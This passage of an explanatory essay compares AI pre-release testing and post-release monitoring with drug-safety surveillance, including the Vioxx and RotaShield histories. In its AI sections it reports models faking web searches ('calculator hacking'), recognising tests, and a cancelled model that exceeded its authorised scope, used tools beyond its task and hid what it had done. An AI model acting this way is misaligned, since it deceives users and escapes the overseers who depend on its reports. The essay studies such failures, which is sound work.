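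Replay did less well when compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. Replay was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, however, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

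Replay's largest error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and pretends to have done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main cause seems to have been differences between OpenAI's simulation and the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. But replay would have revealed the same behaviour in GPT-5.1 before that model's release, even though nobody had thought to test for it. Finding such unexpected faults is its main advantage over ordinary tests, although one fairly common fault is weak evidence that it would find others.

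Models also find replayed conversations hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Newer models may recognise them more often. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks with Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, against 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's answers received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol's received 73. Astra still had far fewer flags after OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

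Replay is also limited in its ability to find rare failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI therefore also uses experts and automated attackers to search for severe failures directly. They can find a rare failure much faster than random sampling, but only if they try inputs that trigger it, and finding it does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

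The method also depends on earlier releases. A developer without users has no conversations to replay, and outside researchers have to rely on public collections. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average when they used one such collection, gathered in 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. Monitoring one model therefore helps the developer build better tests for the next, which supports OpenAI's claim that developers learn things from a model's use that they cannot learn in a laboratory. But the developer applies these lessons in a review before the new model is released.

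### A model that OpenAI's tests stopped

These limits matter much less for common faults. If a model misbehaves in 5% of a certain kind of task, 60 tests of that kind have about a 95% chance of showing the misbehavior at least once. In September 2026, OpenAI's tests found faults in GPT-6.1 Astra evident enough for the company to cancel its release.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October, did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, and tried to hide what it had and had not done.

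OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with a predecessor already on the market, so it needed to know only that the new model deceived people more, not how often it would do so in real use. A model that gives up at every obstacle would pass a test of restraint but be of little use. Saachi Jain of OpenAI said in a statement that developers have to find a line between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

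OpenAI has published no figures for the two evaluations, and because it never released the model, nobody can check how it would have behaved in public. Even so, a developer can usually learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. A model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it, so misbehaviour is hard to dismiss, except where the model may have treated the consequences as simulated. Tests before release are therefore better at justifying a delay than at proving that a release is safe.

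If OpenAI had released the model and relied on monitoring to find the same faults, it might have noticed the unauthorised actions quickly, because it monitors its models' use of tools. The deception would have been harder to find. Users often depend on a model's account of a long task, and if that account is false, they are less likely to notice a problem and complain. Testing before release is most valuable for faults like this, which would weaken later monitoring.

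### When testing itself does harm

Tests can hurt people too. In March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, in its first human trial. Their dose was 500 times smaller than one that had caused no ill effects in monkeys. Within hours, the men's immune systems reacted so violently that several organs began to fail. All six survived after intensive care, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

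Animal tests had missed the danger because the antibody targets a molecule found on certain human immune cells but not on the equivalent cells in those monkeys. The researchers had also dosed the men only about ten minutes apart. Treating one man and waiting a day would have spared the other five. European regulators later advised spacing out the first volunteers in such trials and basing the starting dose on the drug's expected effect in people as well as its safety in animals.

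AI tests have also harmed outsiders, as in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents with their own models, according to MacRumors (2026).

Developers can reduce this danger by cutting a model off from real systems during tests, but this makes the tests less realistic. Williams and colleagues faced this trade-off when they replayed coding tasks, in which a model may change files or send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could have caused the harms they wanted to predict, such as leaks of sensitive information, so they had a second AI model simulate the systems' responses. At first, when another model compared a simulated session with a real one, it picked the simulated one as real only 12% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator copies of the original files, records of past responses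 and read-only access to some services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

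## What monitoring after release can and cannot notice

Monitoring can catch harms too rare for a trial to reveal, but only if somebody records the harm, suspects the product, and can show that the harm happens more often than it would without the product. Drug regulators have methods for each step. AI developers can record much more about how people use their products but usually know far less about what happens to those people afterwards.

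### From suspicion to signal

Monitoring a drug after release usually starts when a doctor or patient suspects that it caused a problem and chooses to report it. The FDA handles about 6 million reports a year on everything it regulates, from vaccines to cosmetics. In March 2026 it began merging seven databases into one that publishes reports in real time instead of every three months. This lets researchers see reports sooner, but someone still has to choose to submit them.

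Nobody could spot patterns by reading that many reports, so analysts begin with software. A common method is the proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tested on reports to Britain's Yellow Card scheme. It takes the share of a drug's reports that name a particular event and divides it by the same share for other drugs. Suppose a database holds 400 reports on one drug, and 20 of them name liver failure. It also holds 100,000 reports on other drugs, of which 1,000 name liver failure. The ratio is

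(20 ÷ 400) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5

Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if there were at least three reports, the ratio was at least 2, and a standard statistical test (chi-squared) gave a value of at least 4, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. The example passes easily, with a chi-squared value of about 63. The European Medicines Agency uses the same ratio and calls the results "signals of disproportionate reporting" to distinguish them from evidence of harm.

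For 15 newly marketed drugs with many reports, the method produced 481 signals over three years. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, and 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses. The other 17% needed further study. They amounted to about 80 possible new harms, or five or six per drug, few enough for experts to examine. The high share of known side effects suggests that the method detects real ones, but it does not show how many the method missed.

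Experts then read the individual reports. They check whether the event followed the drug after a plausible interval, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether another illness or medicine could explain it. The FDA publishes lists of the signals it is considering, but *Potential Signals of Serious Risks/New Safety Information* warns that listing a drug does not mean the agency has concluded that it has the risk.

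### Why a signal is not a rate

A ratio of 5 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. The 400 in the calculation counts reports, not patients, so the ratio would be the same whether ten thousand people had taken the drug or ten million. The ratio also depends on what else people report. Suppose the drug also causes a harmless rash, and patients send in 1,600 reports of it. The 20 reports of liver failure are now only 1% of the drug's 2,000 reports. The ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears, although the risk of liver failure has not changed.

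Analysts cannot find the rate by dividing reports by users either, because people never report most side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with a more intensive search for side effects. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Twenty reports would mean about 330 cases at the median, and between 110 and 1,000 cases across that range. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

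Under-reporting distorts the ratio only if it is uneven. If people reported one case in 17 of every kind of event, all the figures in the calculation would shrink by the same factor and the ratio would stay at 5. But people do report unevenly. The FDA notes that publicity and a product's time on the market can both affect reporting, and that a patient and a manufacturer sometimes report the same case. A news story linking a drug to liver failure could therefore create a signal or strengthen a weak one.

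Voluntary reporting also depends on doctors' habits. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) still describe under-reporting as a major limitation of voluntary systems, and cite earlier evidence that it depends strongly on professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A doctor who waits to be sure before reporting will withhold the early suspicions the system is meant to collect.

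### Searching health records

To learn how often a drug causes an event, researchers also need data on people who took it and had no problem, and insurance claims include those people. The FDA's Sentinel programme can search the claims and health records of about 139 million people whose data were still accumulating in October 2025, according to the Sentinel System's *Active Surveillance of Medical Product Use in the FDA's Sentinel*. The Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* explains that insurers keep their own data and remove details that identify patients. The FDA uses standard software to run the same analysis on each collection.

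Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA used Sentinel to evaluate 11 signals that had emerged after approval, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). One began with a single published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how widely doctors prescribed beta-blockers to children and how often low blood sugar followed. It combined the results with other evidence and approved a warning for all beta-blockers.

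Sentinel can also weaken a suspicion that a drug is harmful, which matters because a false alarm can deprive patients of a useful treatment. A pregnancy registry had suggested that babies had more heart defects if their mothers took the narcolepsy drugs modafinil or armodafinil. The registry was small, and two Sentinel analyses found no such association.

The FDA has recently begun to search Sentinel without a particular suspicion. Software called TreeScan examines many diagnoses at once and flags any that are unusually common among a drug's users. In a trial run on semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, it flagged nausea and vomiting, which are known side effects. It also flagged obesity and sleep apnoea, which are common among people likely to take the drug. Such software cannot by itself distinguish conditions that a drug caused from conditions that patients already had when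 doctors prescribed it.

By the end of 2024, two of these searches had produced alerts that the FDA investigated as possible new signals. It closed both after a preliminary review. Most results matched what trials had already shown. That may be because the trials had found the main risks of these drugs or because the searches missed some, and a handful of searches is too few to tell which.

Claims data also leave out much of the clinical detail a doctor would want. A claim may show that a patient had a blood test but not give the result. The FDA judged Sentinel's main system insufficient for 197 of the 330 safety concerns it considered from 2016 to 2021, often because the data lacked this detail (Sentinel System, 2024). The programme has since linked fuller medical records to claims for more than 20 million people.

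By the FDA's count, 784 Sentinel analyses since 2016 contributed to 12 label changes and one product withdrawal, among other decisions. Those two totals are modest, but many analyses only describe how doctors use a drug, and others support leaving its label unchanged.

### RotaShield and the background rate

Monitoring works best when a harm is rare, easy to recognise and quick to appear. On 31 August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and at the time put about 50,000 young American children in hospital each year. By 7 July 1999 the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into the next and blocks it. All 15 infants recovered, but at least eight needed surgery.

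Some infants get intussusception without any vaccine, so investigators had to work out how many cases to expect. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published the calculation in July 1999, in the CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals had admitted about 51 of every 100,000 infants with the condition each year. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield. Adding together the week after each dose gives about 29,000 years of infant life, so the expected number of cases in those weeks was

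29,000 × 51 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 15

Doctors and others had reported only 11 cases within a week of a dose given before June. The vaccine seemed to have caused no extra cases.

The CDC did not find this reassuring, because it knew that many cases went unreported. It turned to places where researchers could look for every case. In a California health plan, the rate in the week after vaccination was equivalent to 314 cases per 100,000 infants a year, against 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. Only three vaccinated infants in the plan had fallen ill, so after adjustment for age the vaccine might have multiplied the risk by 50 or not raised it at all. Data from Minnesota gave a similar rate of 292. Neither result was conclusive, but they were consistent, and the CDC recommended postponing further vaccinations until at least November. The delay did little harm because the rotavirus season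 was still months away in most of the country.

A larger study, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001), confirmed the danger by comparing 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who did not. Of those with the condition, 17.2% had received the vaccine, compared with 12.8% of the others. The overall difference was small, but 3 to 14 days after the first dose, the odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher than without the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

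The timing of the cases made the harm visible. Intussusception normally affects three to five infants in 10,000 in their first year, and the CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates that the vaccine added one or two. But nearly all the extra cases came within two weeks of the first or second dose, when very few would have happened anyway. In the two weeks after the first dose, the risk was 20 to 30 times the background rate.

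Suppose a vaccine instead caused one or two extra ear infections per 10,000 infants, spread over the year, and half of all infants got an ear infection anyway. Researchers would need about 170 million infants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only about four million babies were born in the United States each year. Monitors face the same difficulty with heart attacks and depression, where missing the extra cases would matter more. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack rarely has reason to suspect a painkiller, which is why the trial evidence on Vioxx was important.

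Monitors also knew what to look for because of testing before release. In trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the vaccine's label listed the condition as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended watching for it. The RotaShield case is strong evidence that monitoring can find a harm that trials could not confirm, but weaker evidence that monitors would have found it as quickly without the trials.

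The discovery led to larger trials for the next vaccines. RotaTeq and Rotarix reached the US market in 2006 and 2008 after trials involving more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk as large as RotaShield's, according to Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version of Sentinel. The trials found no such risk. The CDC also compared voluntary reports on RotaTeq with the expected number of cases and found no excess, but it assumed that 75% of cases had been reported, a much higher share than Hazell and Shakir found for drugs. *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* notes that later studies in other countries did find an increased risk with both vaccines.

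### What AI developers can see

The developer of a hosted model can know how many conversations it has and what it writes in each, so the developer can calculate rates that voluntary drug reports cannot provide. This let OpenAI check its forecast of calculator hacking against real use. Developers also have other sources of evidence, but each has gaps.

| Source | What it shows | What it often misses |
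|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What users asked and what the model wrote or did | What happened afterwards |
| Automated classifiers | Activity that resembles a known problem | New kinds of problem |
| User complaints | Failures that users noticed and reported | False answers that users believed |
| Misuse investigations | How particular people used the model | Misuse spread over several companies' models |
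| Incident databases | Harms that became public | Private harms, and how many people used the product |

The most important gap in monitoring a chatbot is that its logs show its answers but not what happened afterwards. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that their chest pain is probably indigestion, and the conversation ends. The log is the same whether the person felt better an hour later or died of a heart attack. The log also looks harmless if a criminal asks for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice and later uses it to commit fraud by email. Doctors monitoring drugs have the opposite problem, because they can see that a patient's liver has failed but have to work out whether a drug caused it.

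Medical AI has this gap even when a model's task is narrow. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to monitor models that diagnose or predict illness. Hospitals would first test whether the patients or the link between symptoms and illness have changed since release, and then whether the model's accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. Measuring accuracy requires knowing which patients turned out to be ill, and hospitals may learn this late or never. Average accuracy can also hide a decline in one group of patients.

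AI incident databases resemble voluntary drug reports, but most of their entries come from public sources such as the news. Williams and Scurrell (2026) report in *The Watchtower Imperative* that the Stanford AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and laws require reports only of the more serious ones. They also see the rise as a sign that companies are releasing AI faster than anyone can check its safety. They may be right, but the counts alone cannot show this, because AI use and press attention to AI were also growing.

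The background rate matters as much for AI as for vaccines. Lawyers hardly ever cited nonexistent court cases before chatbots, so when invented cases began to appear in legal briefs, there was an obvious reason to suspect AI. Judges and opposing lawyers could also check the citations by looking them up. Sometimes a single report can reveal a problem without statistics, as in 2021, when a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug.

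A gradual harm with many possible causes is much harder to trace. Williams and Scurrell suspect that relying on AI early in a career may stop people from developing professional judgement, but they acknowledge that nobody has systematically documented this. If it happens, it will take years to appear, be hard to separate from changes in education or in the jobs themselves, and not show up in a log of helpful answers.

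### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15%, including some of the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

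ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*). The percentages therefore correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. A test with 3,000 users would have included only about two people from the first group and four or five from the second, too few to learn much about how the model responds to them.

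OpenAI used what it had learned to change the model. It estimated that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, responses that fell short of its standards became 65% less common. It also had clinicians compare the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations on the same subject, and they found 52% fewer undesirable answers. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as undesirable is uncertain. The comparison is still good evidence that the answers improved, but it does not show whether fewer users came to harm.

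The estimates of how many users are in distress are less certain, because classifiers make mistakes and the signs are rare. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others. For every 10,000 users, it will raise about ten false alarms and catch at most seven real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

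Even perfect estimates would not show whether ChatGPT causes distress, because OpenAI gave no figure for similar people who do not use it. If 0.14% of these users would have shown signs of suicidal planning without ChatGPT, it adds 80,000 people a week to that group, but the published figure is equally consistent with 0.16%, which would mean ChatGPT is helping 80,000. Users may also differ from other people before they start. Someone who is already lonely may turn to a chatbot for company, just as people who already have obesity take semaglutide.

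The methods that linked RotaShield to bowel obstruction would be hard to apply to chatbots. Infants received the vaccine on a known date, and any obstruction it caused followed within days. People use a chatbot for months, and their distress may develop slowly or lead them to use it more. OpenAI could give a new model to a random selection of users and compare their later conversations with everyone else's. That would be far easier than a drug trial, but it would compare one version of ChatGPT with another. To learn the effect of using a chatbot at all, researchers would also have to follow people who don't use one.

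OpenAI said it would use the findings to test future models before release, by adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

### Conversations that developers cannot examine

Developers cannot study every use of their models, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships and expect those conversations to stay private. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest asking users to donate their conversations, or analysing conversations in ways that conceal who wrote them. But volunteers may not be typical users, and analysts who remove every identifying detail from a conversation cannot contact the user later to ask what happened.

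Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer does not keep their data. A classifier can still stop a dangerous request as it arrives. But if the developer discovers a new kind of misuse six months later, it cannot search those customers' old conversations to find out when the misuse began. A drug regulator that receives a new warning can usually go back through years of reports and insurance claims.

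Information about a product may also be split between companies. One company may develop the model, another run it on its computers, and a third build the application that people use. Users' complaints to the application's maker may never reach the developer, and the maker may not recognise a flaw that the developer already knows about. If the model has open weights, people can run it on their own machines, in which case there may be no central record.

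Outsiders also find it hard to judge how well a developer monitors its models. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Evidence left out of the public version also led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

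### Borrowing from pharmacovigilance

Researchers have proposed closing some of these gaps with methods from drug safety. Balendran and colleagues (2024) suggested adapting pharmacovigilance to AI. Stein and colleagues want governments to help connect information about where companies have built AI into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. A government that received 50 reports of bad medical advice from a chatbot could then find out whether a thousand or ten million people had asked it for medical advice.

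One proposal is to start with simple figures, such as the number of users, total use and each industry's share of it. The proposal also includes an ombudsman to whom the public could report harm, much as patients report side effects. Companies may resist sharing usage figures, because these can show competitors where to find customers. Publishing details of misuse can also help criminals, so some information would have to stay confidential.

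By late 2026, governments and companies had adopted parts of this approach. The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of some systems and reporting of serious incidents, and California's law also relies on incident reports. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they had put into use, and only 9% of small firms did. Medical AI is more heavily regulated, yet a review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

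None of these measures lets researchers study data across companies the way Sentinel lets the FDA study data across insurers. Sentinel's design might suit AI, since each company could keep its conversations, run the same analysis and share only the totals. Researchers could then compare how often users of several developers' chatbots show signs of distress after a month of heavy use. To find out whether the chatbots caused the distress, they would still need data on people who do not use them, and probably permission to link users' conversations to their health records.

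## Why warnings after release are not always acted on

When monitoring reveals a possible harm, somebody still has to decide whether to warn users, restrict the product or withdraw it. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx four and a half years after a large trial had linked it to heart attacks, while OpenAI took about four days to reverse an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Both companies had evidence of a problem before they acted, and reasons to interpret it favourably.

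### The first warning about Vioxx

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. These drugs block both COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining, and COX-2, a related enzyme that contributes to inflammation. Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to block only COX-2. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999 for osteoarthritis and short-term pain.

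The body uses COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and helps prevent clots, and COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes them. A drug that blocked COX-2 but spared COX-1 would reduce only prostacyclin, so it might cause clots, and with them heart attacks and strokes.

Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than older drugs, and it wanted to use the result to change Vioxx's label, according to a background document for an FDA committee, *VIOXX Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research Study (VIGOR)* (2001). The 8,076 patients all had rheumatoid arthritis and took either naproxen or 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use.

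Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study* gives 2.1 confirmed stomach and bowel events per 100 patient-years with Vioxx and 4.5 with naproxen. But serious clotting events were more common with Vioxx, at 1.67 per 100 patient-years against 0.70 with naproxen. If 1,000 patients took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year, they would have about 24 fewer stomach and bowel events and 10 more clotting events.

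Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The paper published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 counted only 17 of the 20. At least two of its authors had known about all 20 more than four months earlier, according to a Merck memo reported by the Canadian medical journal CMAJ. Berman's highly critical account, *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, adds that the paper gave the risk with naproxen relative to Vioxx, so a roughly fivefold increase with Vioxx appeared as a relative risk of 0.2.

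The authors later replied that the three missing cases did not change their conclusions. Leaving them out was a serious fault, but it does not explain the delay that followed. Even without them, one group had more than four times as many heart attacks as the other (17 against four), and the FDA's own files showed the fivefold difference.

### The naproxen explanation

VIGOR had no placebo group, so either Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. It was plausible because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood platelets less likely to clump together. But Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later told PBS that there had been "very little evidence" for it.

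Naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to account for the whole fivefold difference. Researchers who combined 11 observational studies in 2004 estimated that it prevented about one in seven. An effect of that size would have reduced the difference only to about fourfold.

The FDA took the results to a committee of outside experts on 8 February 2001. Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist, told them that Vioxx carried about the same risk as a placebo. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the committee, saw a clear increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, but he thought naproxen explained at least part of the increase and warned against overstating the risk on the label.

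Berman criticises the committee for not pressing for further studies, and reports that seven of the ten invited experts had declared interests connected to the companies under review. Those interests may have influenced the discussion. But *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) reports that Australian regulators also accepted the naproxen explanation, so conflicts of interest on one American committee don't fully explain why it was accepted.

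The Vioxx label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after Merck had given the FDA the results. The FDA had to negotiate such changes until 2007, when Congress gave it the power to order them. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the agency, told a Senate Finance Committee hearing (*FDA, Merck and Vioxx*, 2004) that the new label did not list the heart attack risk in its "Warnings" section and had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Vioxx sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003.

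### The trial that ended sales

Merck was also running a trial, APPROVe, to test whether Vioxx could prevent polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Half the patients took a placebo, so naproxen could not affect the result. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported the results for the 2,586 patients.

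| | Vioxx, 25 mg a day | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with a confirmed clotting event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Heart attacks | 21 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

In the trial, the risk of a clotting event was 1.92 times as high with Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The trial's outside safety board and its steering committee recommended stopping it about two months early. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004 and withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September. On 7 September, according to Langton and colleagues, it had faxed Australian doctors to reassure them that the drug was safe for the heart.

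Voluntary reports would probably not have revealed the danger of Vioxx, because heart attacks are common even among people who don't take it. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who testified for patients suing Merck, made this point in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*. At the rates seen in the APPROVe trial, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen about two clotting events every three years, one of which would have happened without the drug.

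About two million people were taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it. In 13 hours, they accumulated as much combined time on the drug as patients did in the entire APPROVe trial, but only the trial had a placebo group for comparison.

In a review for the FDA, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Jenkins and Seligman (2005) concluded that the most persuasive evidence against drugs like Vioxx came from a few long controlled trials. Observational studies had mostly found small or uncertain effects, except at the 50 mg dose of Vioxx.

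Randomised trials provided both the first strong warning about Vioxx and the decisive evidence against it. Merck planned to track heart problems in APPROVe, but it ran both trials mainly to support new claims for the drug. If Merck had not wanted to sell Vioxx for preventing polyps, the decisive evidence might have come much later.

### How early the danger was visible

By the end of 2000, Merck's trials in patients with arthritis or back pain had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. Researchers who combined these trials after Vioxx was withdrawn found that the risk was 2.3 times as high with the drug (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). They concluded that it should have been withdrawn several years earlier. But 24 of the 52 heart attacks came from VIGOR, so this result did not rule out the naproxen explanation. Comparisons with placebo alone showed almost no difference, though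 they included too few heart attacks to exclude a threefold increase.

Krumholz took part in a 2009 analysis that avoided this problem by using only trials with placebo groups. It covered 30 trials and 20,152 people, and counted deaths as well as clotting events.

| Data available by | Risk relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93–5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00–1.96 |
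| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07–1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16–1.76 |

By June 2001 the evidence was strong enough to justify a prominent warning and a trial to settle the matter. The case for immediate withdrawal was weaker, because the result was borderline and repeatedly checking accumulating data raises the chance of a false alarm. Outsiders could not have done this analysis at the time, because some of the data became public only through lawsuits.

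Medical records could have given a warning at about the same time. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) studied 3,218 British patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure after being prescribed Vioxx. They checked whether each patient was more likely to have been using the drug in the three months before the event than in earlier periods. This method compares patients with themselves, so lasting differences between people, such as a family history of heart disease, cannot distort the results.

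The method would have detected the danger of Vioxx within two years of its launch, while a more conventional comparison with other patients would have taken three. The two-year result probably exaggerates the risk because prescriptions were rising, so patients were more likely to be using Vioxx in later periods whether or not it harmed them. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for.

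Merck could have run a trial specifically to answer the question. At the rates later seen in APPROVe, the trial would have needed about 6,500 patient-years for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With about 8,000 people, as many as in VIGOR, it could have reached that total in ten months. Giving people in pain a placebo for that long would have been hard to justify, but the trial could have enrolled people who did not need a painkiller, as APPROVe did. A trial begun soon after the 2001 meeting might have produced an answer by 2003.

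### The claim that the first 18 months were safe

The APPROVe paper stated that the increased risk became apparent only after 18 months. In the first 18 months, 22 patients on Vioxx and 20 on placebo had clotting events. After that, the numbers were 24 and 6. *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (Prakash, 2006) reported that Merck had argued in court that short-term use was safe.

The figures were always weak support for this argument. For the first 18 months, they were compatible with anything from a risk about a third lower than with placebo to one more than twice as high. The paper had also reported a statistical test suggesting that the relative risk changed over time. Its P value was 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a change that large about 1% of the time. The researchers had planned to use the logarithm of time in the test but had used time itself. The correct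 calculation gave a P value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Merck's chief scientist said the company had found the error itself and quickly told the FDA, according to the trade magazine MM&M. In June 2006 the journal deleted or weakened the paper's statements about an 18-month delay. Physician's First Watch (2006) reported that Merck still maintained that the risk rose only after 18 months.

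Another weakness of the original analysis was that it left out events more than two weeks after a patient stopped taking the drug, as HealthDay explained. For the final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), researchers tried to follow every patient for at least a year after treatment. Heart attacks, strokes or certain deaths occurred in 59 people who had taken Vioxx and 34 who had taken placebo. The relative risk changed little over time, and the data were consistent with an early increase in risk that lasted for a year after patients stopped. People who took Vioxx for only a few months may therefore have been at risk too, and withdrawing the drug may not have protected users immediately.

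### How many people Vioxx harmed

Graham told the Senate that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30–40% of the victims had probably died. These figures are an extrapolation, not a count of cases. He applied the increases in risk from two trials, VIGOR and APPROVe, to the millions of Americans who had used the drug, who differed from the trial patients in age, health and dose.

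Graham and his colleagues had also studied patients in a large health plan and estimated nearly 28,000 extra cases, a figure Graham called extremely conservative. This estimate is smaller partly because it compares Vioxx with Celebrex, a rival drug that also targets COX-2.

Without Vioxx, many patients would have taken another painkiller. Jenkins and Seligman thought the evidence was most consistent with a higher risk from all anti-inflammatory painkillers, including the older ones. Withdrawing Vioxx earlier would therefore have prevented fewer heart attacks than a comparison with placebo suggests, and more patients would have had bleeding ulcers. But even the lowest of these estimates is a very large number of people.

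### The cost of delay

A simple formula gives the harm that a dangerous product does before it leaves the market:

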